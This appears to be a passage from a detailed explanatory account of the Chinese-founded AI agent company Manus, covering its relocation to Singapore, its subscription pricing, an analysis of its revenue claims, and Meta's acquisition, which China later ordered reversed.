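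By 9 May, the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the rules covered the investment and, if not, why not. Semafor, which broke the story, wrote that the inquiry followed criticism of the deal by people in the technology industry. The Treasury probably questioned other firms too. In Mondaq's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started*, lawyers describe hearing that it was contacting American investors that spring, soon after the program began.

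Josh Wolfe of the venture firm Lux Capital wrote on X that Benchmark's investment "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund wrote that Benchmark's partners were not Chinese assets but were "def assets to China". Both men work for firms that compete with Benchmark. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that some other venture capitalists had considered the deal a national security risk. Sequoia Capital, another American firm, had already separated from its Chinese arm after years of similar criticism.

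Benchmark declined to comment, so its defense is known only from Semafor's anonymous sources, who expected the firm to repeat its lawyers' arguments. One added that Manus kept all its data on servers outside China run by Western companies. The data's location is not part of the legal test, but it mattered to people worried about Chinese access to their files.

Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, had argued more generally against cutting ties with China. In April he wrote that limiting sales of Nvidia's H20 chips there would speed up Chinese AI rather than slow it down. He did not respond to Semafor's questions about Manus.

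Semafor's reporter gave two reasons to doubt the claim that Manus did not advance AI. Ji had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities nobody had deliberately built in, and in 2024 he had released open models intended to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. These facts show that Ji could do more than write wrappers, but they matter little to the legal question because the rules do not depend on whether a product advances the field in general.

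The reporter thought $75 million was too little to fund much AI research, but still wanted the government to vet the deal. He also worried that slow vetting might ruin investments. Having to notify the government would not by itself have caused such a delay, because Benchmark could have filed the notice after paying.

At a Senate hearing on 8 May, senators asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether the deal was in the national interest. Smith called it "a really good question" but avoided answering it. He said the United States should bring the best people to the country, where they would find the money to build companies.

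The Treasury has not published a decision on the investment. Trivium China writes that the scrutiny appeared to fade after Manus moved to Singapore. But the move could not have changed the legal status of Benchmark's purchase, which under the rules depends on what Benchmark knew about Manus at the time of the deal. More likely, the political pressure eased or the Treasury accepted the lawyers' explanation.

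### The move, step by step

Butterfly Effect already had a company in Singapore, registered in August 2023 under a Cayman parent, according to the TMTpost report *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (Zhang, 2025). The journalist Zhang is not the co-founder Zhang Tao.

After the Benchmark investment, the company's leaders discussed setting up a headquarters outside China, according to The Information. The founders and some investors also considered splitting the business, with Manus focusing on foreign markets and a separate company handling China.

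In May, Xiao Hong, Ji and Zhang Tao moved to Singapore, The Decoder reports. On 18 June, at the SuperAI conference in Singapore, Zhang Tao announced that the company had its headquarters there and offices in Tokyo and California. The website also listed Singapore as the headquarters, according to Malay Mail (2025). At about the same time, advertisements for Manus appeared at bus stops and subway stations, City News Service reports in *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*.

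On Monday 7 July, Manus called in most of its employees in China and told them about "adjustments to the company's structure", according to San Yan Pro. It had chosen more than 40 core technical staff, out of about 120 people in China, to move to Singapore. The other 80 or so faced dismissal. The company offered them severance under one of two formulas, "N+3" or "2N", where N is usually a month's pay for each year of service. An employee with two years at the company would receive five months' pay under the first and four under the second.

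Reports from July 2025 agree that only about a third of the employees in China moved to Singapore. Chambers, citing press reports, writes that most did, but the July reports are better evidence because reporters were hearing from staff at the time.

The company was hiring in Singapore while it dismissed people in China. Zhang reported that advertisements for AI engineering and similar jobs offered S$8,000 to S$16,000 a month. The top of that range is about US$150,000 a year, nearly double the highest engineering salary the company had advertised in China in March. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and California.

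Manus withdrew from the Chinese internet within a few days. On 8 July, visitors in China still saw a message on Manus's website that a Chinese version was under development. By 11 July, they saw a notice that Manus was not available in their region. The company had also emptied its Weibo and Rednote accounts, and Asia Business Daily's *'Second DeepSeek' Manus Halts Service Development in China* adds that it deleted its WeChat account.

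The deleted posts included the announcement of the partnership with Qwen. Alibaba's team had enthusiastically shared that announcement in March. Employees told the Chinese outlet Blue Whale News that work on the Chinese version would not continue.

Manus announced its new Singapore headquarters in June 2025 and dismissed its Chinese staff in July, so either month is a defensible date for the move. Trivium China gives June, and the newsletter article *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* gives July. An earlier article in the same newsletter, *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech*, says that the founders moved Manus to Singapore in 2024 to use models such as Claude. That year cannot be right, because Chinese reporters were still visiting the developers' office in Wuhan in March 2025. The error may come from confusing the move with the earlier registration of the Singapore company.

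### What stayed in China

The Beijing company that developed the early version of Manus remained registered in China after the move. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) writes that operational control had passed to the Singapore company by mid-2025. Lin, in *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*, reports that Manus shut down most of its operations in China in July, which suggests that a small part continued.

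Nobody outside the company knows how the software and its rights passed from one company to the other. Cui Fan, a professor who advises China's Ministry of Commerce, considered this the main question for Chinese regulators. In a January 2026 article translated by Trivium China, he wrote that they should examine which technologies people and companies in China had transferred abroad, when, and how. Even then, it was unclear what ties the company and its executives still had to the mainland, according to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal* (2026).

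Chinese investors also remained shareholders. eWeek's *Meta Acquires AI Startup Manus in $2B Deal* (2025) reports that when Meta announced its purchase in December 2025, it promised that no Chinese ownership would continue after the deal. Meta would not have needed to promise this if the Chinese investors had already sold.

HeyGen, a start-up that makes AI videos, had gone further. It moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to American ones, Zhang writes. The American rules count Chinese founders and investors toward the ownership limit even if a company's headquarters is in Singapore, so Butterfly Effect may still have counted as Chinese after it moved.

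### Why the company left

The company explained very little. According to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025), it told The Paper, a Chinese news site, that it had adjusted some teams to improve operational efficiency. TechNode's *Manus explains China exit and global shift, highlights open-source agent approach* (2025) also lists a global strategy among the stated reasons. Efficiency does not explain well why Manus dismissed about 80 people in China while advertising jobs in Singapore at much higher pay.

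Xiao was a little more open in a post on 10 July. He wrote that a company in a global market has many troubles unrelated to its business or its value to users. He did not name them, but he almost certainly meant politics. He also wrote that he hoped to prove that founders born in China could make successful global products "in the new environment".

Reporters and analysts gave more specific reasons. A source close to the company told Zhang that the company could not get advanced Nvidia chips and that this had slowed development. Two Singapore outlets also reported that its head of research had blamed American export controls. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how Manus worked, since the company rented its main models and virtual computers from suppliers. A chip shortage would have mattered more for the Chinese version, which was supposed to run on Chinese computing platforms.

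Access to American models is a better explanation for the move. TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025) attributes the company's absence from the Chinese market to its dependence on these models. Shen Meng, an analyst quoted by Zhang, thought that a headquarters in China also limited what the company could do with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. But Manus had launched on Claude while its engineers were in China, so the company did not need to move to get access, though moving probably made it less afraid of losing that access.

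Other writers emphasize American capital. UTS attributes the move to fear of the outbound investment rules and to the founders' wish to sell the company for billions. Cui wrote that American restrictions had "undoubtedly" driven Manus to gradually cut its ties to China. The timing supports these accounts, since the talks about a new headquarters followed the investment and the founders left in the same month the Treasury's inquiry became public.

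However, the move could not change the status of the money Benchmark had already invested, and it did not solve the ownership problem for the next American investor. It may still have helped in practice, because an investor facing public criticism would find a company in Singapore easier to defend than one in Beijing.

Manus's Chinese connections could also put off customers. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the company closed its China team to reduce geopolitical risk, because Americans increasingly saw such connections as a danger. Since the first week, people had been asking where Manus kept their data. An agent that reads a company's files and logs in to its accounts needs more trust than a chatbot, so this worry could reduce sales even if no government acted on it.

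Trivium China argues instead that weak demand in China was the fundamental reason for the move. It quotes Xiao's estimate that foreign users might be five times as willing to pay for software, and pay in dollars worth seven yuan each, which made the foreign market "at least 35 times bigger". Multiplying five by seven is valid only if the first figure compares prices without converting currencies; otherwise it counts the exchange rate twice. Either way, the estimate explains why Xiao sold abroad, but he had been doing that from China for years, so it does not explain why he moved the engineers.

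Most of the evidence therefore points to political risk in the United States, which affected the company's customers, suppliers and investors at once. The founders had shown the same concern by refusing money from local governments in China, which suggests that Benchmark and the Treasury's inquiry sped up a separation the founders already had reasons to want.

Some observers doubted that the strategy would work. A Bloomberg column reprinted in The Star, *Manus AI's 'de-China' playbook is a trap* (2025), criticized it within days of the layoffs. The Internet Governance Project later doubted that American regulators would ever accept such companies as non-Chinese. It pointed to TikTok, which had long separated its foreign business from its Chinese one and still had to give American investors majority control of its US operations. The project also noted that a newer American law, the COINS Act,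 replaces the fixed ownership limits with a broader test of "direction or control".

The Chinese government eventually refused to accept the separation when it prohibited the sale to Meta. Butterfly Effect has since partly reversed its withdrawal from China. By October 2026, it was preparing a product for Chinese users and advertising 17 jobs, all in Beijing, while its overseas headquarters remained in Singapore, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

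## Paying users and revenue, March to December 2025

Butterfly Effect began charging for Manus on 28 March 2025, about three weeks after the launch, when most applicants were still on the waiting list. It had good reason to charge early, because it was paying Anthropic an average of $2 per task, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Osawa's *Salesforce and Manus Show the High Cost of Agents*. Osawa thought these operating costs limited the company more than its shortage of servers did.

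Manus offered its first subscriptions as a test. Manus Starter cost $39 a month and came with 3,900 credits, the units in which Manus bills for work, while Manus Pro cost $199 a month and came with 19,900. Starter customers could run two tasks at once and Pro customers five, and both had priority at busy hours, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agent Developer Manus Adds Mobile App and Subscription Plans*. The company also said it was working on "optimizing our current usage rates", which suggests testers were already using up their credits quickly.

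Bloomberg Law's *China's Manus Turns Its AI Agent Into a $39 Subscription* (2025) called Manus's pricing aggressive for a service still in testing. The Pro plan cost a dollar less than the ChatGPT plan that included OpenAI's Operator and Deep Research.

On 12 May, Manus announced in an X post, which Apidog reproduces, that it had dropped the waiting list. TechNode's *Chinese AI agent platform Manus opens public registrations* (2025) gives the date as 13 May, which it was in China. The change had probably begun earlier, since TechRadar's *Manus, the much-hyped Chinese AI, has opened up public access* reported in April that anyone who downloaded the app or signed up seemed to get in.

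Every user now received 1,000 credits once and another 300 each day, enough for one modest task. Unused daily credits lapsed. According to a user's blog post, Ludditus' *I sort of tested Manus AI* (2025), people could also earn 500 credits by referring a friend and 100 by rating a finished task. At the subscription price of one cent per credit, the reward for each rating was worth about a dollar.

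Manus added two more plans that month. One cost $19. Wiggers (2025) reported on 20 May, in *Agentic AI platform Manus launches a paid plan for teams*, that the other was for teams and cost $39 per person, with a minimum of five people sharing 19,500 credits.

### How many tasks a plan bought

Credits covered the tokens the models read and wrote, time on a virtual computer, and outside services such as financial databases. A long task therefore cost both the user and the company more than a short one.

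Manus' *What are credits?* gives three examples of credit use. A chart of basketball players' scoring took 15 minutes and 200 credits. A wedding invitation web page took 25 minutes and 360 credits, and a web app that reported events in the night sky took 80 minutes and 900 credits. At a cent per credit, the agent cost roughly $7 to $9 an hour.

Sacra puts the usual range at 200 to 900 credits per task. Those are the lowest and highest figures in Manus's examples, so Sacra probably took the range from them rather than measuring it. The table uses this range to show how many complete tasks a month's credits would cover.

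| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Tasks at 900 credits | Tasks at 200 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter, March 2025 | $39 | 3,900 | 4 | 19 |
| Pro, March 2025 | $199 | 19,900 | 22 | 99 |
| Team of five, May 2025 | $195 | 19,500 | 21 | 97 |
| Entry plan, December 2025 | $20 | 4,000 | 4 | 20 |

For a Starter customer, this meant a large task once a week or a small one every weekday or so. The 300 daily credits, which Ludditus says paying users also received, helped most with small jobs, since they could fully cover a 200-credit task each day. If Manus used the daily credits first, as its later rules specify, a 900-credit task took only 600 from the monthly allowance, and Starter covered six such tasks a month if they were run on separate days.

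Some outside tests fell near the bottom of the range. The Standard reported that an article of several thousand Chinese characters used about 200 credits. *It's free to start using this amazing Chinese AI chatbot* says Manus took more than 20 minutes and about 250 credits to produce a detailed report on the shares of a small fuel company. The writer was pleased with the report but warned that the free credits would not last long.

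One heavier user told the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald that tasks used about 1,500 credits on average, according to 雷达财经's *Manus恢复"单身"身价再涨，但战场已"大变天"* (2026). At that rate, Starter covered two tasks a month and Pro covered 13. A new user's 1,000 free credits plus the first daily 300 would not have covered one. This is one user's complaint, but Wiggers also wrote that longer tasks could use thousands of credits.

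### Who paid, and what they complained about

Sacra names Japan, the Middle East and the United States as Manus's biggest markets by revenue in August 2025. It doesn't give each market's share of revenue, and no other source confirms the order. Japan's place on the list is plausible, since the company had an office in Tokyo by June.

Butterfly Effect did not give a subscriber count in its December announcement, but its revenue puts limits on it. If every customer had paid $199 a month, the company would have needed about 42,000 of them to make $100 million a year. At $17 a month, the lowest price listed in December, it would have needed about 490,000. The actual number was presumably between the two, well below the two million people the company had once counted on its waiting list.

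According to 虎嗅网's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026), the industry's biggest criticism of Manus was once its high price. 雷达财经 reports that among rivals at the time, Baidu's Xinxiang and the Chinese version of ByteDance's Coze Space were free, while Genspark, a similar general agent, had plans at $10, $25 and $50 a month.

Credits also made the bill hard to predict. The recruiter with ten résumés could not know whether Manus would read them in one pass or spend half an hour repairing a faulty script. Manus refunded credits if a task failed because of a technical fault on its side. The published rule does not mention completed tasks with wrong results, such as the invented data in Business Insider's test. A customer who asked for corrections would normally have paid for the extra work too.

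Manus became cheaper during the year. In October, subscribers got half off the credits used by the Lite version of the agent. By December, according to Manus' *What are the rules for credits consumption?*, a $20 plan came with 4,000 credits, slightly more than the Starter plan had offered for $39. 前沿哨所's *AI Agent Manus Surpasses $125 Million in Annual Revenue* (2025) lists prices from $17 to $167 a month. These are probably the monthly rates for annual plans, since twelve months at $17 cost about as much as ten at $20.

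The company was less generous to free users. In May, a free user who came back every day could apparently use 9,000 credits a month from the daily allowance. The December rules capped this at 1,500. If a free task had cost the company close to the $2 Osawa reported, one task a day would have cost about $60 a month, more than a Starter subscriber paid.

### Three figures and two measures

Ji Yichao gave the company's first revenue figure on 20 August 2025, at an event in Singapore held by the payments company Stripe. He said Manus had a revenue run rate of $90 million and was "about to hit $100 million", according to *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

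A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $90 million corresponds to about $7.5 million a month. The company had not necessarily received $90 million. Deep News' *Manus Reveals Revenue Run Rate of $90 Million* (2025) notes that Ji did not disclose how he calculated his figure.

Ji said that annual prepayments should not count as revenue when they arrive. Suppose a customer pays $240 in August for a year of service. The company earns $20 of that in August, which adds $240 to the annual run rate. If it counted the whole payment as August revenue and multiplied by twelve, the same customer would add $2,880. Xiao Hong said this kind of miscounting would have put Manus's run rate above $120 million. The founders deserve some credit for publishing the lower number, although they also publicized the higher one.

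Other reports of $90 million do not independently confirm Ji's figure. Sacra presents the same number as its own estimate for August. Amazon's *Manus Selects AWS to Power General Purpose AI Agent Serving Millions Globally* (2025), a press release about a customer, repeats it.

On 17 December, Manus reported that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) and that its total revenue run rate was over $125 million.

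| Date | Figure | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | $90 million | Revenue run rate | Ji, at the Stripe event |
| 17 December 2025 | Over $100 million | Annual recurring revenue | Manus |
| 17 December 2025 | Over $125 million | Total revenue run rate | Manus |

ARR is the yearly value of current subscriptions if nobody joins or leaves. The run rate also includes sales that may never recur. If a customer pays $39 for a month's subscription and $19 for extra credits, ARR rises by $468, but the run rate rises by $696, even if the customer never buys extra credits again.

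The two December figures differ by about $25 million a year, or $2 million a month, which Manus attributed to "usage-based and other revenue". Extra credits probably account for much of the usage-based revenue. Manus did not explain the other revenue, but it may include some income from Monica, the company's older browser extension, since Manus was reporting its total revenue.

### Did revenue grow by 20% a month?

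The August figure is a run rate, so the comparable December figure is $125 million. Revenue on this measure rose 39% in about four months, or 8.6% a month compounded.

Manus claimed much more, saying in its December post that it had been growing by more than 20% a month since it released version 1.5. It dates that release to 16 October, almost exactly two months before the post.

Growth of 20% a month for two months multiplies revenue by 1.44. Dividing $125 million by 1.44 gives a run rate of about $87 million in mid-October, slightly below the $90 million Ji had announced in August. If the 20% refers to total revenue, the company had not grown for two months before version 1.5 came out. It had also either failed to reach the $100 million that Ji thought was close, or reached it and fallen back.

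A pause would not be very surprising, because in July the company had dismissed most of its staff in China and OpenAI had released a competing agent to a far larger audience. The improvements in version 1.5 may well have revived sales.

But Manus did not specify which measure had grown by 20%. If it meant ARR, subscriptions were worth about $69 million in October and $100 million in December. If other revenue stayed at $25 million, the total would have been about $94 million in October, a little above August's figure, and would then have grown by about 15% a month. On this reading too, growth was slow between August and October. The company could also have based the claim on a single good month. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but they rule out steady growth of 20% a month from August to December, which would have produced a run rate of about $187 million.

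### The fastest start-up to $100 million?

The December post also called Manus the fastest start-up in the world to go from zero to $100 million, "eight months after launch". Manus had launched more than nine months earlier, on 5 March. Eight months is about right counting from the first subscriptions at the end of March. 前沿哨所 also counts from the start of paid service, which it dates to April.

Lovable, the Swedish maker of a tool that builds websites and apps from written requests, announced $100 million in ARR in July 2025, eight months after launch. Manus therefore matched that speed at best, and only if the weeks when nobody could pay for it are excluded. Lovable was also growing faster at a similar size. A Sacra headline put it at $84 million in ARR, growing 36% a month, a pace that would take it to $100 million in under three weeks.

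Cursor, the code editor whose users had given the Manus team its idea, took longer than Manus to reach $100 million in ARR. It came out in 2023 and reached that level at the end of 2024, by Sacra's figures. Its ARR then grew fivefold in five months, to $500 million by May 2025, whereas Manus's run rate rose 39% in four months.

Genspark is a closer comparison because it sold the same kind of product. According to Sacra, its annualized revenue grew from $10 million in mid-April 2025 to $36 million in May. HeyGen, a video start-up that had also left China, had $35 million in ARR in 2024, according to TechNode. Manus was among the fastest-growing software companies of 2025, but several others grew at similar or higher rates because customers were trying all kinds of AI products.

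### What 147 trillion tokens might have cost

Manus reported in December that it had processed 147 trillion tokens and created 80 million virtual computers since launch. That averages about 1.8 million tokens per computer, not far from the 1.475 million in the earlier 50-step example.

The cost of those tokens depends mostly on how many were read from the cache, which is billed at a lower rate. The table prices all 147 trillion at Claude Sonnet's list rates for input.

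| Assumption | Average price per million tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every token from the cache | $0.30 | $44 million |
| Same share from the cache as in the 50-step example | $0.40 | $59 million |
| No cache | $3.00 | $441 million |

The highest total is unrealistic, given how much effort Ji's team put into caching. But even the lowest total treats every token as input. At Ji's ratio of one output token to 100 input tokens, and Claude Sonnet's output price of $15 per million tokens, output could have added another $22 million.

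Revenue over the same period was much lower than the run rates suggest. If the run rate climbed in a straight line from zero in late March to $90 million in August and $125 million in December, Manus earned roughly $53 million in all. At Claude's list prices, its input and output tokens together would have cost more than that.

Manus did not necessarily lose money on each task. Some of the other models it used cost less than Claude, and large customers often negotiate discounts. Nobody outside the company knows how it divided the work among models or what it counted as a processed token. Calculating its profit would also require the cost of the virtual computers, data services, advertising and staff.

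The totals suggest that much of the use was free. At one cent per credit, $53 million buys 5.3 billion credits, or about 66 for each of the 80 million computers. The published example that used the fewest credits used three times that many. Even at the December price of half a cent, the average would be only 133. Many of those computers must have served free users or Wide Research subagents.

*Gross Profit per Token*, by the investor Tunguz, gives Manus a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half its revenue went to the direct costs of providing the service. DoNews's *大厂夹缝中的Manus* (2026) also says about 50%, compared with 75% to 80% for traditional online software. At the December run rate, a 50% margin would leave about $5.2 million a month for computing.

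Tunguz divides the 147 trillion tokens evenly over nine months, which gives 16.3 trillion a month. At that volume, the $5.2 million would come to 32 cents per million tokens, just above Claude's price for cached input, leaving almost nothing for output or virtual computers. December's volume was probably above the nine-month average, which would leave even less money per token. Manus could therefore have had a 50% margin only if it received large discounts, used cheaper models for much of the work, or left the cost of free users out of the calculation.

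### Estimates for 2026

Revenue seems to have risen much faster after December. Sacra, an outside firm, estimates that Manus reached $450 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, up from $127 million at the end of 2025, an average growth rate of about 23% a month.

Sacra's number is the midpoint of a range The Information reported that June. Reuters, which could not verify the report, describes the range as a run rate of $400 million to $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought the company. 虎嗅网 credits the same range to Caixin and The Information but calls it ARR, and concludes that revenue had grown four to five times. If the new figure is a run rate, it should be compared with December's $125 million, which puts growth at 3.2 to four times.

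Meta announced its purchase of Manus less than two weeks after the company published its December figures. DoNews reports that Meta then offered Manus to more than ten million advertisers through its advertising software, and asks how much of the 2026 growth came through that software. None of the published estimates separates customers gained this way from those Manus gained on its own.

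## The sale to Meta and its reversal

Butterfly Effect was looking for new investors in December 2025 when Meta offered to buy the whole company. In *Meta buys fast growing AI firm Manus in 2 billion dollar deal*, Gülen (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's price of $2 billion matched the valuation the company wanted from those investors. That was four times its reported valuation in April.

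Meta opened talks in the middle of the month, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed to finish before the new year, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed on terms in about ten days, very fast for a purchase of this size. Manus accepted because expanding worldwide without a partner like Meta would have been hard logistically and financially. New investors could have helped pay for computing, but they could not have put Manus in front of the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

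### The announcement and the terms

The companies announced the sale on 29 December. Meta said it would use Manus to "deliver general-purpose agents across our consumer and business products", including its assistant, Meta AI, according to Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). Meta had few agent products of its own, and its Llama models had lost ground to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors were also asking when Meta's heavy spending on AI would bring in money, and Manus already had paying customers.

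Manus wrote that after the sale it would continue to sell subscriptions through its own app and website and operate from Singapore. Xiao Hong said the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". He became a vice president at Meta, reporting to its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan. About 100 employees joined Meta with him, according to *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup* (Smith, 2025).

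Neither company disclosed the price. Most reports put it at $2 billion or a little more. The Wall Street Journal later reported $2.5 billion, plus $500 million to retain employees, and The Decoder added these to get the $3 billion in its headline. The $500 million pays staff for future work and does not go to shareholders, so $2.5 billion is a better upper figure for the price of the company itself.

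Meta also promised that no Chinese investor would own any part of Manus after the sale, and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. The promises helped in Washington, where Senator John Cornyn of Texas had responded to Benchmark's investment in the spring by asking on X who thought Americans should "subsidize our biggest adversary in AI". The promises were less welcome in Beijing, where some officials had held up Manus as proof of China's strength in AI. The Decoder reports that these officials now worried about the United States taking technology that Chinese engineers had built.

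Reports disagree on whether the sale was completed. *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* described it as awaiting government approval, and many later headlines said that China had "blocked" it. But the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says the deal closed in December 2025, and Manus later gave 29 December as the acquisition date. China therefore reversed a completed purchase, which is much harder than stopping one in advance.

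### A proven product, or a team and a head start?

| Date | Event | Value of the company | Revenue run rate | Value divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Benchmark's investment | About $500 million | Not published | Unknown |
| December 2025 | Sale to Meta, usual figure | $2 billion | $125 million | 16 |
| December 2025 | Sale to Meta, higher figure | $2.5 billion | $125 million | 20 |
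| October 2026 | New investment | $4 billion | $400–500 million (estimate for June) | 8 to 10 |

Meta may have paid this price because people were already buying the product. Whether 16 times revenue was expensive depends on how fast sales would grow. Constellation Research's *Meta hopes to accelerate its AI agent plans with Manus acquisition* (2025) repeated Manus's claim of 20% growth a month. At that rate, the run rate would pass $1.1 billion within a year, and Meta would have paid less than twice that. At 8.6% a month, the average from August to December, it would reach about $336 million, and Meta would have paid six times that.

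Manus grew faster than even the higher of these rates in its first six months with Meta, according to the estimates for June 2026. That makes $2 billion look cheap in hindsight, although Meta's own advertisers may account for some of the growth. The price also matched the valuation Manus was seeking, but this supports the explanation only loosely, because Manus set that valuation itself and no other investors are known to have accepted it.

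Xiao reported to the executive in charge of operations, while Meta's AI researchers worked under Alexandr Wang. The Decoder took this as further evidence that Meta wanted a product more than a research group.

The other explanation is that Meta paid mainly for people and time. Divided among about 100 employees, $500 million is roughly $5 million each, which is a lot to spend on keeping them if the product didn't need them. Wang praised the team as "world class at exploring the capability overhang of today’s models", meaning it was good at finding uses for abilities that models already had. But Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* notes that Meta bought the entire company. In some other recent deals, large companies had only hired a start-up's staff or licensed its technology.

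After losing Manus, Meta stepped up work on its own agents and released an app called Muse, according to Deutscher. DoNews reported in October 2026 that Muse had over five million downloads in less than a month. Meta could evidently build a popular agent itself, and buying Manus gave it one perhaps nine months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had already worked with the Manus team for several months and may have learned from it.

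Subscriptions and their growth explain most of the price better than the technology does, since Manus ran on models from Meta's competitors and its basic design had been public since March 2025. The retention money suggests that Meta also thought the growth would stop if the team left.

### The review and the prohibition

At a press briefing on 8 January 2026, a South China Morning Post reporter asked China's commerce ministry whether it was reviewing the sale for breaches of export controls. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates the exchange. The spokesman, He Yadong, said the government supported international business that benefited both sides, but that companies had to follow Chinese law. Cash and Xu reported for Reuters that the ministry would "assess and investigate" the purchase with other departments.

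He named several areas of law, including technology exports, outbound investment and the transfer of data abroad. Chambers stresses that these were areas to look into, and that the ministry has never publicly found a violation in any of them.

In late March, the Wall Street Journal reported that Manus's leaders could not leave China. According to Chambers, the Journal described officials interviewing two executives and advising them not to leave for the time being, which is less formal than the exit ban many accounts describe. The advice was probably as hard to ignore as an order, because the company was under investigation. Lianhe Zaobao identifies the two as Xiao and Ji Yichao and says they were under exit restrictions. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

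On 27 April, China's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, which published the decision. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported it in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). According to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), the statement was one line long, gave no reasons and did not mention Meta.

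Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed case in which China used such a review to undo an international AI deal. The decision came less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. O'Melveny's lawyers thought the timing "hardly accidental" given US-China rivalry, but the commission has not connected the decision to the visit.

Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". The reply did not specify which country's law applied. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains that foreign investors must notify the Chinese office before they take control of a business in certain sensitive fields. Meta had this duty only if Manus was still a Chinese business, rather than simply a Singapore company.

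### Why the move to Singapore did not end China's claim

Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in the country "directly or indirectly". The review rules, in force since 2021, apply when a foreigner gains control of a business in a field such as key technologies or important internet services. Zhou explains that even a minority stake counts as control if it gives the investor a strong influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

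Chambers explains how the office may have applied these rules to Manus. The business began in Beijing and moved to Singapore with much the same product, technology and core team, so when Meta bought the Singapore company, it indirectly gained control of something that people in China had created. The decision's wording supports this reading, because it prohibits the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and does not mention shares in any particular company.

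Chambers acknowledges a gap in the reconstruction. The rules mention buying the shares or assets of a "domestic enterprise", and the company Meta bought was not one, although the related company in Beijing still existed. The office did not explain which companies, people or technology it counted as part of the project, or exactly how the law connected them to the sale.

Meta could not test the argument in court or before a higher agency, because security review decisions are final under Chinese law. The rules do allow the parties to consult the office in advance, change a deal during the review or accept conditions. Chambers infers that such talks probably took place and failed, but no public record confirms it.

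China had no direct power over a share register in Singapore, but it did have power over the related companies in Beijing, Chinese investors and two executives who were in China. This probably explains why a single sentence from the commission was enough to enforce the reversal of a deal between two foreign companies.

Zhou suggests that the authorities had other worries, including the export of Manus's algorithms and its methods for coordinating several models. Chambers is more cautious, noting that the entry it examines in China's list of controlled technologies covers certain speech and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. That description does not fit a product made for customers abroad well, and the public evidence does not show that Manus's technology was on the list.

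The argument based on data is even weaker. Zhou writes that Manus reportedly depended on large amounts of data connected to China, but the company had not opened the service there and says it stores its data in the United States and Singapore. The argument based on people and engineering work is easier to defend because both came from China.

American regulators also look past a company's place of registration, so the facts that undermined Benchmark's Cayman Islands argument in 2025 helped China's case in 2026. Chambers compares the Manus decision with the TikTok case. In 2020, the United States reopened a 2017 purchase and ordered TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which is registered in the Cayman Islands, to sell its American business. The US government gave its reasons, though, and TikTok challenged a later law up to the Supreme Court, where it lost. ByteDance eventually kept a stake of just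 under 20%, while China required Meta to give up Manus completely.

### The political case

According to Lianhe Zaobao, Chinese state media accused Manus of going abroad by "taking a bath", which means washing off a company's Chinese origins to escape Chinese regulators. Yuyuan Tantian, a widely read commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, tried to reassure other founders. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* argued that the government was not forbidding AI companies to expand overseas, but called the decision unusual in timing and force, at a time when international competition in AI was becoming "white-hot".

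A Chinese disputes lawyer makes the economic argument more fully in an analysis published by Chambers. Start-ups in China benefit from affordable engineers, plentiful data, good infrastructure and cheap electricity. If the best of them move abroad and sell themselves to large American companies, China pays part of the cost of developing the technology but loses the result. Such a company may even buy a start-up to remove a competitor. Stopping one prominent sale would warn other start-ups against doing the same.

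The argument about engineers fits Manus well, but the rest fits poorly. The agent ran mainly on American models, and most of the company's funding before the sale came from the round Benchmark led. Meta also kept the service running and offered it to advertisers, rather than shutting it down as a competitor.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China was "willing to play hardball" over AI skills, and compared the ban with American export controls and limits on investment in China. This may be the simplest explanation for the ban. For several years, each government had been making it harder for the other country to get AI technology, and Manus had run into the American rules before the Chinese ones.

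### Taking the companies apart

Chinese law required the parties to restore the situation that existed before the purchase. By then Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, and lawyers at O'Melveny compared the task to unscrambling eggs.

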